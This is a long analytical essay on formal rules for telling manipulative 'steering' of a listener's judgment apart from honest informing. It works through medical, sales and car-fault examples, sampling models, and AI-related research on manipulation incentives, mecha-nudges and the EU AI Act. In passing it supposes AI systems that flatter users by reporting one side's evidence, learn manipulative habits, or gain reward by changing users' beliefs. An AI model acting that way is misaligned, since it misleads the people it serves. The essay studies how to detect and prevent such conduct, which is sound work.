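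A specification can use Karni and Vierø's distinction between learning of something entirely new and discovering a link between things one already knew about. Someone who knew of a medicine and of dizziness, but assumed that the medicine couldn't cause dizziness, has all the concepts she needs and only has to stop treating the combination as impossible. In either case, a speaker who prompts the discovery has told her something about the world. A checker should count that as evidence, and count as steering only the difference between her new belief and the belief that the new information supports.

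### When there are too many hypotheses to add up

A computer can easily add up the 256 combinations of eight diseases, but a diagnostic network with 500 diseases has about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ combinations, too many for any computer to go through one by one. The structure of some networks allows shortcuts, but in general the checker has to approximate.

One way to approximate the full posterior is to run the same type of Markov chain that may describe the listener, but for far longer. But the checker's chain can have the same bias as the listener's if it starts at the illness the speaker named and stops too soon. Running several chains from very different starting points gives some protection. If they disagree, the chains haven't run for long enough. Agreement doesn't prove that they have, because they may all have missed the same remote group of hypotheses.

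The checker may need only upper and lower limits on the correct probability. Suppose she adds up the most plausible combinations and finds a total weight (prior times likelihood) of 4 inside the focal set and 1 outside it. If she can show that all the remaining combinations weigh at most 0.5, the correct probability lies between 4/5.5 and 4.5/5.5, or between 73% and 82%. A message that raises a listener from 40% to 70% certainly helps, because the midpoint of 55% is below this range. If a message raises a listener from 70% to 85%, the midpoint of 77.5% is inside the range, so the checker can't tell whether the message helps until she narrows the limits.

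Comparing two fully specified hypotheses avoids the sum, as in the Markov chain. A checker can therefore work out exactly how much more likely one combination of diseases is than another, even if she can't calculate the probability of either. But most questions that matter to patients, such as whether they have malaria at all, cover an enormous number of combinations.

### Choices and values

No evidence could show that a shopper should like a hat, so there is no reference posterior for liking it. The yardstick can still apply to the factual beliefs behind a choice, such as whether the hat is waterproof.

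This also applies to influence on choices, which often works through beliefs. *Attention to Entropic Communication* (2023) models a sender, Alice, who wants a receiver, Bob, to take the action that suits her. She leaves his preferences alone but changes his expectations until her preferred action looks best by his own standards. A checker could detect this by measuring the beliefs that determine Bob's action. Measuring beliefs that don't affect any action would reveal little, even if those beliefs were accurate.

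A more accurate belief can still lead to a worse choice. Suppose a burglar alarm is worth buying only if the yearly risk of burglary is above 2%. The correct risk is 1.5%, and a couple who haven't thought about burglary put it at 0%. A neighbour's story raises their estimate to 2.5%. Their estimate is now off by 1 percentage point instead of 1.5, but they buy an alarm that isn't worth buying. A specification that protects decisions therefore has to account for the threshold at which the listener acts, as well as how far the listener's estimate is from the correct one.

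If a message changes what the listener wants but not her factual beliefs, a checker can't use the reference posterior to judge it. The checker can instead use the silence baseline or ask whether she later endorses her choice, but neither shows that the choice was correct.

### Who gets to calculate the posterior

Whoever calculates the reference posterior decides what people ought to believe. A government could set it so that its critics counted as manipulators, and a company that sells an AI system could set it to favour its own products. Even an honest checker can be wrong. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that the truth of many claims has changed over time or is in dispute around the world. Kepler blamed common opinion for his attachment to circular orbits. If a checker of his day had used that opinion as the reference, anyone who suggested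 an ellipse would have counted as misleading people.

One reply is to judge a message by the listener's own premises. The checker then tests only whether the message moved her away from conclusions that her own beliefs support, so someone with unpopular views gets the same protection as everyone else. This removes much of the checker's authority, but it still has to estimate what she believes, decide which facts she knows, and supply a prior for anything she had never thought of.

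Another reply is to replace the single reference with an interval that covers every reasonable set of premises. Suppose informed people put a risk at between 10% and 25%, and a message raises a listener's estimate from 2% to 12%. The new estimate is closer than the old one to any value above 7%, so the message helps wherever in that range the right answer lies. If informed opinion ranged from 5% to 25%, the message would hurt if the right answer were below 7%, and the checker would have to withhold judgment. Intervals keep a checker from enforcing one side of a real dispute. But somebody has to decide which premises are reasonable, and a speaker who can manufacture disagreement can widen the interval until no message fails the check.

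A narrower rule could cover only questions with checkable answers, such as whether a patient has malaria or whether a street floods within the year. Critics could then check the reference's track record. If it gives 15% to a thousand cases, about 150 should turn out to be true. The answers must come from a source that the speaker hasn't influenced. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 online consultations in which doctors chose a diagnosis from an AI system's list 84.2% of the time. The doctors could see the list, so the figure measures agreement rather than accuracy.

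Restricting the rule this way excludes many of the political, religious and moral questions on which people most fear manipulation. That is a serious drawback, but a checker who claimed to know the correct probability of a disputed political doctrine would have exactly the power that the objection is about. The objection is much weaker for medical and financial advice, where outcomes eventually become known. There, a checker can publish her premises, use an interval where experts disagree, and correct her estimates as results come in.

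## Stating a rule that separates steering from informing

Four probabilities are enough to state a rule on steering. J(m) is the listener's expected judgment after a message m, averaged over the samples that might come to mind, and J(0) is the same average with no message. P(m) and P(0) are the reference posteriors with and without the message's evidence, so they are equal when the message contains no evidence.

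None of the four rules below appears in the literature in this form, though each is related to published work. The same four messages can serve as a first test of each rule.

| Message | J(0) | J(m) | P(0) | P(m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor asks about malaria | 0% | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| An insurance agent asks about stomach cancer | 0% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| A garage owner who has already blamed the gearbox adds that it could be water in the fuel or a rat in the wiring | 60% | 75% | 60% | 60% |
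| An estate agent with ten test results reports one pass | 50% | 60% | 50% | 50.1% |

The garage figures are invented. In the last row, the buyer wrongly believes the agent picked the result at random, but P(m) takes into account how the agent actually picked it. A good rule should permit the doctor's question and forbid the other three messages.

### Matching the evidence

The simplest rule requires the listener's judgment to move as far as the evidence warrants and no further. With a tolerance of ε, the matching rule is:

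|(J(m) − J(0)) − (P(m) − P(0))| ≤ ε

The quantity between the bars is the amount of sampling steering, so this rule forbids all steering larger than ε. If ε is five points, the rule correctly forbids the insurance agent's question, the garage owner's remark and the estate agent's report. But it also forbids the doctor's question, which moved her patient 20 points without supplying evidence. Raising ε can't fix this, because the doctor and the insurance agent caused the same shift.

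The matching rule can forbid even pure informing. Suppose a listener misreads one memory in ten, so her answers drift towards 50%, as the noisy-recall model predicts. A laboratory result that should raise her estimate from 50% to 90% then raises it only to 82%. Because her judgment has moved eight points less than the evidence warrants, the rule forbids telling her the result.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the philosopher Moti Gorin holds a related view, describing manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. The entry also gives an objection to treating every non-rational influence as manipulation. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may change a smoker's mind without telling him anything new, and they are not obviously manipulative. The doctor's question is a milder example of this kind of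 influence.

A checker can still use the matching formula to measure how much of a shift the evidence doesn't explain, but not to tell whether the unexplained part did harm.

### No worse than silence

The silence rule turns the earlier comparison of errors into a requirement. The listener must end up no further from the reference posterior than she would have been without the message:

|J(m) − P(m)| ≤ |J(0) − P(m)|

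This rule permits the doctor's question and forbids the other three messages. It also permits the laboratory result, since an error of 8 points is much better than one of 40.

Carroll and colleagues review a proposal by Richens and colleagues with the same structure, in which an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off on balance without it. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) describes a similar, older account by the philosopher Robert Noggle, in which a manipulator intentionally influences someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they conform less closely than they otherwise would to certain ideals. The phrase "than they otherwise would" serves the same purpose as the silence baseline. It also covers a speaker who keeps a belief from changing, for example by keeping a patient talking about food poisoning when she was about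 to think of malaria.

The weakness of the silence rule is that it allows large exaggerations. The patient began 15 points below the reference, so any judgment up to 15 points above it passes, and a doctor who sold malaria tests could frighten her into an estimate of 30%. Real evidence can allow even more exaggeration. Suppose a salesman has one good fact that should raise a customer's estimate from 10% to 50%. Any judgment from 10% to 90% is then no worse than silence, so he can exaggerate by up to 40 points and still pass.

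A tighter version compares the message with a plain statement of the same evidence. If the plain statement would have left the customer at 45%, 5 points below the accurate 50%, the salesman's version has to leave him between 45% and 55%. Where there is no evidence to state, as with the doctor's question, the message is still compared with silence, so this version closes most of the gap for facts but none of it for bare suggestions. Somebody must also decide which wording is plain, and the work on frames shows that even "survive" and "die" are not neutral.

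The silence rule can also permit a trick that happens to make someone's estimate more accurate. If the gearbox really had an 80% chance of being at fault, the garage owner's far-fetched alternatives would have moved his customer's estimate closer to the right answer, from 60% to 75%. The customer might well object to how he was led to the new estimate, even though he would have no complaint about the estimate itself.

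### Surviving reflection

A checker may be unable to calculate the reference posterior but able to give listeners more time. Let R(m) be the judgment a listener would reach if she heard the message and went on thinking for much longer. The reflection rule requires at least half of the shift to survive:

(R(m) − J(0)) / (J(m) − J(0)) ≥ 1/2

If the doctor's patient settles on 15% after long reflection, she keeps three quarters of the shift in her estimate. The insurance agent's customer drops from 20% back to about 0.1%, losing almost all of his shift. The garage owner's customer returns to 60%, which fits the finding that implausible alternatives have less effect when people have more time.

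The formula allows some falling back. A rule that allowed none would forbid the doctor's question, because her patient drops from 20% to 15%. The formula also gives extra time only to the listener who heard the message. If the checker also gave it to the patient who wasn't asked, she would probably think of malaria by herself. Both patients would then end at 15%, and the rule would forbid the question because there would be no difference between them.

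The reflection rule and the silence rule can disagree only when thinking for longer would not take the listener to the reference posterior. If reflection does lead all the way there, both rules depend on which side of the midpoint between J(0) and J(m) the reference posterior lies, so at least half of the shift survives exactly when the message passes the silence rule.

This happens to the estate agent's buyer, who believes the agent picked the result at random. On that assumption 60% is correct, so more thought doesn't change her judgment, and the rule wrongly permits his report. The rule can also miss reminders that make other memories harder to recall, because more time may not reverse that effect.

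Carroll and colleagues discuss the related idea of asking users of recommender systems afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Approval is weaker evidence than survival, because a customer who now thinks he has a 20% chance of stomach cancer will probably approve of having been warned.

### Even-handed selection

The other three rules judge what a message does to a listener. The even-handedness rule judges how the speaker chose it, and requires the choice not to depend on the answer the speaker wants:

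Pr(m | facts, speaker wants A) = Pr(m | facts, speaker wants B)

A checker applies the rule by holding the facts fixed and reversing the speaker's stake. If the insurance agent earned his commission when customers left without a policy, he would not bring up stomach cancer. The garage owner would not mention the rat if he made his money from wiring. The estate agent would report one of the parts that failed if the stake were reversed. The doctor would ask about malaria either way, so the rule gives the right verdict on all four messages.

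The checker should reverse only those "wants" that have no bearing on the truth, such as those that depend on who pays. An honest doctor wants her patient to take malaria seriously because of the facts, and it would be absurd to forbid her question because she wouldn't have asked it if she had wanted to hide the illness. A flattering chatbot has no preferred answer of its own, so the checker should reverse the opinion the user has just voiced. The chatbot may let that opinion determine which topic it discusses, but not which side's evidence it reports.

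The insurance agent might say that every conversation brings something to mind, and he had to start somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this kind of defence with the example of a man on his way to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people on a crowded train, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

The even-handedness rule doesn't take effects into account, so it gives the wrong result when a speaker's motive doesn't match the effect on the listener. The doctor who lost a patient to a rare disease and now raises it with everyone passes, however badly she misleads them. The agent who thinks only of his commission fails when he asks a homeowner who lives beside a river about floods, even though his question leaves her better informed.

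The verdicts below include these two cases and that of the prosecutor who designs an investigation for a judge who makes no mistakes. The even-handedness rule, which would seem best from the names alone, misclassifies two cases, and the silence rule misclassifies one.

| Message | Matching | Silence | Reflection | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, malaria | Forbids (wrong) | Permits | Permits | Permits |
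| Insurance agent, stomach cancer | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Garage owner, unlikely alternatives | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Estate agent, one pass out of ten | Forbids | Forbids | Permits (wrong) | Forbids |
| Prosecutor, designed investigation | Permits (wrong) | Permits (wrong) | Permits (wrong) | Forbids |
| Doctor, rare disease raised with everyone | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Permits (wrong) |
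| Insurance agent, floods beside a river | Forbids (wrong) | Permits | Permits | Forbids (wrong) |

The estate agent's row assumes that the checker knows how he chose the result.

### Information a limited reader can use

All the rules so far treat the doctor's question as containing no evidence, which makes it hard to say what she gave her patient. Computer scientists have a measure that fits. Encrypting an English sentence leaves it with exactly as much information, in the ordinary mathematical sense, about its French translation, yet a translator can no longer use it. V-usable information counts only what a given class of readers, V, can extract:

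I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the average surprise, in bits, of the best reader in V who predicts Y without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the same for the best reader who sees X. If V contains every possible reader, the measure reduces to ordinary information. If V contains only limited readers, merely rearranging X can raise the measure. The doctor's question is similar to decryption in that it let the patient use facts she already had about her trip and her fever.

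Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, use this measure to study influence on AI agents. They define a mecha-nudge as a change in how choices are presented that systematically influences AI agents without materially degrading the choice for people. The definition depends on outcomes, so a seller can create a mecha-nudge unintentionally by copying a successful competitor. Formally, the change must increase the usable information for machines and must not reduce the usable information for people by more than a tolerance ε. The second condition resembles the silence rule, but it compares the new presentation with the old one instead of with silence.

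They applied the measure to more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. GPT-5-mini, standing in for the version of ChatGPT that most shoppers use, decided whether to select or pass over each listing in the analysis. A second model then learned to predict those decisions with and without the listing's text. The text supplied 0.645 bits out of a possible 1 in listings from before ChatGPT's release, and 0.143 bits more in later listings. Having an AI model reword old listings without changing the facts added only 0.018 bits, so AI-polished prose doesn't explain much of the rise. For human readers, the estimated change was a loss of 0.015 bits, indistinguishable from zero.

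These figures don't show that anyone steered the agents towards buying. More usable information means that the agent's decision became easier to predict from the text, and Frey and Ethayarajh point out that this could happen because good listings became easier to select or poor ones easier to reject. The data are also observational, so they can't establish that ChatGPT caused the change. And since Y is the agent's decision, the measure would rise just as much if the agent became predictably wrong. A rule on steering that uses this measure should make Y the right answer, such as whether the patient has malaria.

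Even then, the measure treats the listener as if they had the skill of V's best reader. Frey and Ethayarajh say their condition on human readers concerns what people in the aggregate could do, rather than what a typical person would do. A reader who has learned to discount the insurance agent's question loses nothing by hearing it, so the measure may show no harm however frightened the agent's actual customers are.

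Scoring the actual listener avoids this. Suppose the patient's and the customer's estimates both rise from 1% to 20%. A person who has the illness then gives the truth 20 times as much probability as before, a gain of 4.32 bits. A person who doesn't have it loses 0.31 bits. The correct probabilities are 15% for the patient and 0.1% for the customer, so on average the patient gains 0.39 bits from the doctor's question and the customer loses 0.30 bits from the agent's. The average gain equals the fall in the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so requiring it not to be negative is the silence rule with a different distance.

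### Hidden influence and faulty attention

Philosophers mostly define manipulation by how it works. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide.

Whether steering someone's sampling is covert depends on what the listener has to be unaware of. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) favour a definition of subliminal techniques that covers a person's unawareness of the attempt to influence her, of how the influence works, or of its effect on her beliefs and decisions. They want a separate check for each. The insurance agent's customer knows that the agent is trying to sell him something, but he doesn't know that naming an illness makes it seem more probable, or how far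 his own estimate has risen. The same is true of the doctor's patient. The agent's and the doctor's questions would therefore both count as hidden influence if unawareness of the mechanism is enough, but not if the attempt itself must be hidden.

So the distinction between the two depends on the word "exploiting", which needs its own definition. Defining it by whether the agent leaves his customer worse informed would repeat the silence rule.

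Openness doesn't guarantee safety either. The participants in Enke's experiment knew exactly how the computer chose which numbers to show them, and many still ignored the ones it left out. Covertness is also hard to measure. Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people whether a system changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes.

Noggle's account comes closer to the mechanism. He holds that attention, like belief, can fail to meet a standard, and that it does so when someone attends too much to something barely relevant to the choice. The insurance agent's customer makes this mistake, since one of the few possibilities he samples is an illness he almost certainly doesn't have. The doctor corrected the opposite mistake, because her patient wasn't attending to malaria at all.

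The difficulty is deciding whose standard counts. Noggle uses the influencer's, so on his view a speaker who sincerely tries to bring someone closer to what the speaker considers ideal isn't manipulating, even if the speaker is culpably wrong. This excuses the doctor in the rare-disease example, which may be right if the question is whether to blame her. Werner illustrates a consequence of this view with an imaginary man, Egon, who believes that other people's minds are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. Egon lies, frightens and flatters, but on Noggle's view he never manipulates anybody, because he never moves them away from what he considers ideal for them.

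A rule built on the reference posterior uses an objective standard. Noggle rejected such a standard because reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance, and about which information is relevant. His objection is strong for emotions but much weaker for the probability of malaria. He also rejected using the listener's own standard, because a speaker who didn't know it could never tell whether she was manipulating the listener. A similar problem arises when a checker calculates the posterior from the listener's premises, because the speaker may not know them.

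Michael Klenk thinks a manipulator's fault lies in her negligence rather than her aims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks she uses a method of influence without regard to whether it reveals reasons to the listener. This would cover the company that keeps whichever description of a treatment sells more.

No rule about samples can cover every kind of manipulation. Suppose a couple know that a burglar alarm isn't worth the price, but a salesman nags them until they buy it. Their estimate of the risk never changed. Noggle's later theory, published in 2025, includes such cases because it treats manipulation as getting someone to make a mistake, which here is acting against their better judgment. A specification for steering has to leave nagging to another rule.

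### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues sort definitions of manipulation by AI systems along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. In one of their examples, which shows all four, a speaker who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about real recent crashes. He gains if you stay behind (incentive), he chose the subject for that reason (intent), and you don't know why he brought it up (covertness). You may overestimate the danger and miss your flight (harm). The silence rule deals with harm, and even-handedness deals with incentives and intent.

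An AI system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Researchers look for such incentives by drawing a causal diagram of the system's decisions, the things they affect and the reward. If a path runs from the decisions to the reward through the user's beliefs, the system can increase its reward by changing those beliefs. A designer can sometimes remove the path, or train the system as if its outputs had no effect on the user's beliefs. Both approaches build in even-handedness from the start instead of testing for it afterwards.

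But an incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A system may never learn to exploit one, and a language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating human writing even if its training objective creates no such incentive. Many useful systems also have the incentive by design. For example, a program that orders maths exercises to help students learn more has to change what they believe.

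Requiring intent would narrow the rule. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, a system intends an action if it performs the action, had alternatives, and rates none of them higher given its own goals and beliefs about the world. A definition without intent is too broad, as Carroll and colleagues show with a system that tries a covert and harmful message once, at random, while exploring. But applying a definition that includes intent requires knowledge of the system's goals. A checker can partly avoid this requirement by reversing the speaker's stake, which means changing only what the speaker gains, and watching whether the messages change. A single random message wouldn't fail this test, because it is equally likely under either stake. However, a checker can't reverse a goal that the system acquired in training and that nobody knows about.

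People are least likely to agree on the harm axis, because someone has to decide which changes in a person are bad. Some researchers avoid this decision by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would classify the maths program as manipulation, and that a person can ask to be influenced. The matching rule has a milder form of the same defect, since it would at least permit informing if listeners responded fully to evidence.

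### One rule or two

One reason to use both the silence rule and even-handedness is that they produce different errors. A better reason is that the silence rule allows a range of judgments, and a speaker with something to sell will aim for the profitable end of it. A doctor who profits from malaria tests can leave her patient believing the chance of malaria is 15% or 30% without breaking the silence rule, but even-handedness forbids her to choose 30% because it earns her more.

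Akbulut and colleagues give other reasons for measuring process as well as outcome. They argue that an evaluator can check a model's behaviour before its release, and that trying to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if the attempt fails. Many philosophers would agree at least that harm isn't the only thing that makes manipulation wrong, because manipulating someone for her own good can still seem wrong.

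The argument against using two rules is that each adds its own mistakes. Suppose each rule wrongly forbids 10% of harmless messages and misses 20% of harmful ones, and that their mistakes are independent. A specification that forbids messages breaking either rule misses only 4% of the harmful ones but blocks 19% of the harmless ones. If it forbids only messages that break both, it misses 36% of the harmful ones and blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

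Legislators have tended to require several conditions at once. The version of the EU's AI Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, which Franklin and colleagues analyse, prohibited subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if they had the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, by impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision, and caused or were likely to cause significant harm. Each added condition protects innocent speakers but also makes it easier for guilty ones to escape the prohibition. A law with heavy fines has good reason to be this cautious. A developer deciding what its own chatbot should say has less reason, because if a rule wrongly blocks a sentence, the chatbot can usually say something else.

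There is also an objection of principle to a strict process rule. If a message makes the listener's belief more accurate, it is unclear how the speaker's motives have harmed her. The homeowner by the river would rather hear about floods from a greedy agent than not at all, and the rule would keep the agent quiet. The objection seems right about the homeowner but is wrong about the prosecutor's judge. Her belief is perfectly accurate, yet she convicts 300 innocent people because the prosecutor chose what she could learn.

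The difference between the homeowner and the judge suggests when to apply each test. Every message should pass the silence rule, in the tighter version that uses a plain statement where there is evidence to state. A message that reports facts should also pass even-handedness, because a listener can't work out by reflection what the speaker never told her. A message that only names a possibility or revives a memory doesn't need to pass even-handedness, since the listener already has the facts to judge it by. Applied this way, the two tests give the right verdict in all seven cases in the table.

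The rule has two drawbacks. The doctor who sells malaria tests can still push her patient's estimate to 30%, because her question reports no facts. Preventing this would require the rule to also cap how far a bare suggestion may overshoot. Requiring even-handedness about facts would also forbid a defence lawyer's closing speech. Courts allow one-sided speeches because the other side gets to make one too, so the rule needs an exception for settings where the listener is sure to hear both. That exception would not cover a customer alone with a salesman or a chatbot.

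## A worked example with four hypotheses

The listeners' judgments so far, such as the patient's rise from 0% to 20%, were invented. A rule that works on them may fail on judgments that a sampling model produces. With only four hypotheses, a checker can calculate every judgment by hand and see where each rule goes wrong.

A woman's car won't start, and exactly one of four faults is to blame. Given everything she knows, the correct probabilities are:

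| Label | Fault | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Flat battery | 0.40 |
| A2 | Wiring chewed by a rat | 0.05 |
| B1 | Blocked fuel filter | 0.35 |
| B2 | Failed fuel pump | 0.20 |

Somebody asks her how likely it is that the fault is electrical. The focal set is A, which contains A1 and A2, so the reference posterior is 0.45.

She samples with the Markov chain of Dasgupta and colleagues, in a simplified form. She runs two chains of three steps each and answers with the share of the six samples that fall in A. Each step proposes one of the other three faults with probability 1/3 and accepts it with probability min(1, ratio of the two posteriors). The starting hypothesis doesn't count as a sample. If nobody says anything, both chains start at B1, because a blocked filter stopped her last car. (Dasgupta and colleagues would draw the unprompted starts from the prior. They do give an unprompted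 reasoner as many chains as a prompted one, so that only the starting points differ.)

### The chain step by step

From B1, the chain proposes A1 a third of the time and always accepts, because A1 is more probable. It also proposes A2 a third of the time but accepts only one time in seven (0.05/0.35), which gives 0.048. For B2 the figure is 1/3 × 0.20/0.35, or 0.190. The remaining 0.429 is the probability of staying at B1. The same calculation fills in the other rows:

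| From | To A1 | To A2 | To B1 | To B2 | Total in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.500 | 0.042 | 0.292 | 0.167 | 0.542 |
| A2 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| B1 | 0.333 | 0.048 | 0.429 | 0.190 | 0.381 |
| B2 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.417 |

To find where a chain is likely to be after two steps, multiply the probability of each position after one step by the matching row, then add up the columns. For a chain that starts at B1, this gives:

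| After | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Total in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Not counted |
| Step 1 | 0.333 | 0.048 | 0.429 | 0.190 | 0.381 |
| Step 2 | 0.389 | 0.050 | 0.360 | 0.201 | 0.439 |
| Step 3 | 0.398 | 0.050 | 0.351 | 0.200 | 0.448 |

The average of 0.381, 0.439 and 0.448 is 0.423. Both chains start at B1, so 0.423 is also her expected judgment without a message. It is 0.027 below the reference.

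No single listener answers 0.423, because an answer based on six samples must be a multiple of one sixth. Individual answers have a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the effects below are averages over many listeners like her.

### Naming the battery or the wiring

A passer-by who knows nothing about the car says it could be the battery. His remark provides no evidence, so the reference stays at 0.45. If the remark moves the start of one chain to A1, her expected judgment rises to 0.455, very close to the reference. If he keeps talking about batteries and both chains start at A1, her expected judgment rises to 0.486, which is further from the reference than if he had said nothing.

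The figure for A1 is easy to check. From A1, the chance of moving to any other fault is 5/6 of that fault's posterior, so one step is equivalent to staying put with probability 1/6 and otherwise drawing a fault from the posterior. The chain starts in A, 0.55 above the reference, and this excess shrinks to a sixth with every step, giving 0.092, 0.015 and 0.003 after the first three steps. The average of these is 0.036, which agrees with the judgment of 0.486.

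Mentioning rats has the opposite effect, even though the hypothesis it brings to mind, chewed wiring (A2), is an electrical fault. A chain at A2 accepts every proposal, and two of the three hypotheses it can propose are fuel faults. When both chains start at A2, her expected judgment falls to 0.409.

| Both chains start at | 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.461 |
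| A2 | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.438 |
| B1 | 0.381 | 0.423 | 0.442 |

The effect of the start fades quickly here because any fault can follow any other. Statisticians usually discard the early part of a chain to remove this effect, as *A Conceptual Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods* (2019) explains, but a listener who did the same after only three steps would have little left. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* bases numerical estimates on the latest sample, partly because the start affects it least. If this driver answered from the third sample of each chain alone, starting both chains at A1 instead of B1 would raise her expected judgment from 0.448 to 0.453, a difference of only 0.004 before rounding.

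### Adding real evidence

Now a diagnostic device shows a warning light that is twice as likely with an electrical fault as with a fuel fault. The passer-by reads it out without naming a fault. Doubling the weights of A1 and A2 gives 0.80 and 0.10, compared with 0.35 and 0.20 for the fuel faults, so the reference rises to 0.90/1.45, or 0.621.

Her chains still start at B1 but now use the new ratios. They are in A with probability 0.429, 0.547 and 0.592 after the first, second and third steps, which averages 0.522. Her answer rose by 0.100, but the evidence justified a rise of 0.171. It fell short because her chains stopped before the warning light had its full effect, not because she misunderstood the light.

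People often update too little, but usually by less than the driver does. *Responsiveness to feedback as a personal trait* reports that, for all but the most extreme prior beliefs, people changed their beliefs after feedback by less than Bayes' rule requires. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, measured the shortfall at different strengths of evidence. A computer picked one of two decks of cards at random, and 500 participants saw a card from it and judged which deck it was. A card twice as probable under one deck as under the other is exactly as strong as the warning light. On the fitted curve, people treated such a card as having about 96% of its real strength, measured by the change in the logarithm of the odds. By that measure, the driver gives the warning light 58% of its strength, and she would need nearly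 forty steps per chain to reach 96%.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the model, since the participants were given both possibilities and didn't have to think of them. But Augenblick and colleagues also found that people overreacted to signals that were right less than 64% of the time and underreacted to stronger ones, and the model can't reproduce that overreaction with these starting points. If the warning light were only 1.1 times as probable with an electrical fault, the driver's estimate in the model would still move too little, by 0.015 instead of 0.024. According to the curve fitted to the participants' answers, people treat such evidence as about one and a half times as strong as it is. A checker who relied on this example alone would expect honest speakers to leave listeners short of the reference every time.

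### What the rules decide

The matching rule lets a judgment move only as far as the evidence warrants. It needs a tolerance, which is set here at 0.02. The silence rule compares the judgment's distance from the reference with and without the message. The reflection rule requires half the shift to remain after longer thought, which in this model always leads to the reference.

| Message | Judgment | Reference | Matching: unexplained shift | Silence: distance with message, without | Reflection: share of shift that survives |
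|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, one chain moved | 0.455 | 0.450 | 0.032, forbids (wrong) | 0.005, 0.027, permits | 86%, permits |
| Battery, both chains moved | 0.486 | 0.450 | 0.064, forbids | 0.036, 0.027, forbids | 43%, forbids |
| Chewed wiring, both chains moved | 0.409 | 0.450 | −0.014, permits (wrong) | 0.041, 0.027, forbids | None, forbids |
| Warning light, chains still at B1 | 0.522 | 0.621 | −0.071, forbids (wrong) | 0.098, 0.198, permits | 198%, permits |

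The matching rule gives the right result for only one message, the repeated talk of batteries, which it forbids. It also forbids the reminder that nearly corrected her judgment, and it permits the talk of rats because the harm is small. It forbids the honest report of the warning light because she updated too little. A tolerance wide enough to permit the report (0.071) would also permit the repeated talk of batteries (0.064).

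The silence rule gets all four right, provided the checker scores silence against the updated reference too. If the checker used the old reference for silence, silence would be off by only 0.027, and the honest report, off by 0.098, would appear to have made her judgment worse. Using the old reference for both judgments would give the same wrong result, because her judgment after the honest report (0.522) is further from the old reference (0.45) than her judgment after silence (0.423).

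The silence rule can't use the matching rule's tolerance either. The repeated talk of batteries leaves her only 0.009 worse off than silence would, and the talk of rats 0.014, so a tolerance of 0.02 would permit both. Effects this small may not matter to one driver, but a checker has to choose a tolerance for each rule separately.

The reflection rule must test whether the shift in judgment falls back when the driver thinks for longer. After the warning light, the shift nearly doubles, which is why the table shows 198%. A rule that required the judgment to stay within 0.02 of where the message left it would wrongly forbid reporting the light, because more thought takes the driver from 0.522 to 0.621. It would even rule out silence, since her unprompted judgment moves from 0.423 to 0.450 with more thought.

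### Evidence and a suggestion in one message

Most real speakers do both at once. The passer-by might read out the warning light and add that the problem could be the battery, or that rats have been getting into engines lately. The reference is 0.621 in every row below, and the listener's unprompted judgment is still 0.423.

| Added to the warning light | Judgment | Unexplained shift | Distance from reference |
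|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.522 | −0.071 | 0.098 |
| Battery, one chain moved | 0.610 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Battery, both chains moved | 0.698 | 0.105 | 0.078 |
| Chewed wiring, both chains moved | 0.496 | −0.097 | 0.125 |

The matching rule now permits only the second message, so the passer-by may report the warning light only if he also mentions the battery. The combined message leaves his listener better informed, because the suggestion makes up for her slow updating. But the rule was meant to protect listeners from steering, and in this case it requires the passer-by to steer her.

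The silence rule and the reflection rule both permit all four messages. The silence rule allows an overshoot as large as the listener's original error, and this overshoot has grown with the evidence. The highest judgment that passes rises from 0.477 without the warning light to 0.819 with it.

Comparing each message with a plain statement of its evidence narrows the range of judgments that pass. The plain report leaves her 0.098 from the reference, so the message about rats, at 0.125, now fails. This is an improvement, because that speaker blunted the effect of the evidence while giving it to her. But the message that moves both chains to the battery still passes, although it overshoots by 0.078. Because she updates slowly, the plain statement leaves her well short of the reference, and a message can therefore push her above it, up to 0.719, and still pass. If a listener updated fully on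 the plain statement, no message that moved her away from the reference would pass, so the tighter rule is strictest for the people who least need protection.

### If the checker has the listener wrong

All these verdicts depend on assumptions about the driver that nobody can observe directly. The table below changes one assumption at a time and gives the resulting verdict on the helpful reminder, where one chain starts at the battery and the other starts wherever it would have started anyway.

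| Assumption | Judgment without, with reminder | Matching | Silence | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.423, 0.455 | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| Unprompted chains start at random, in proportion to the posterior | 0.450, 0.468 | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |
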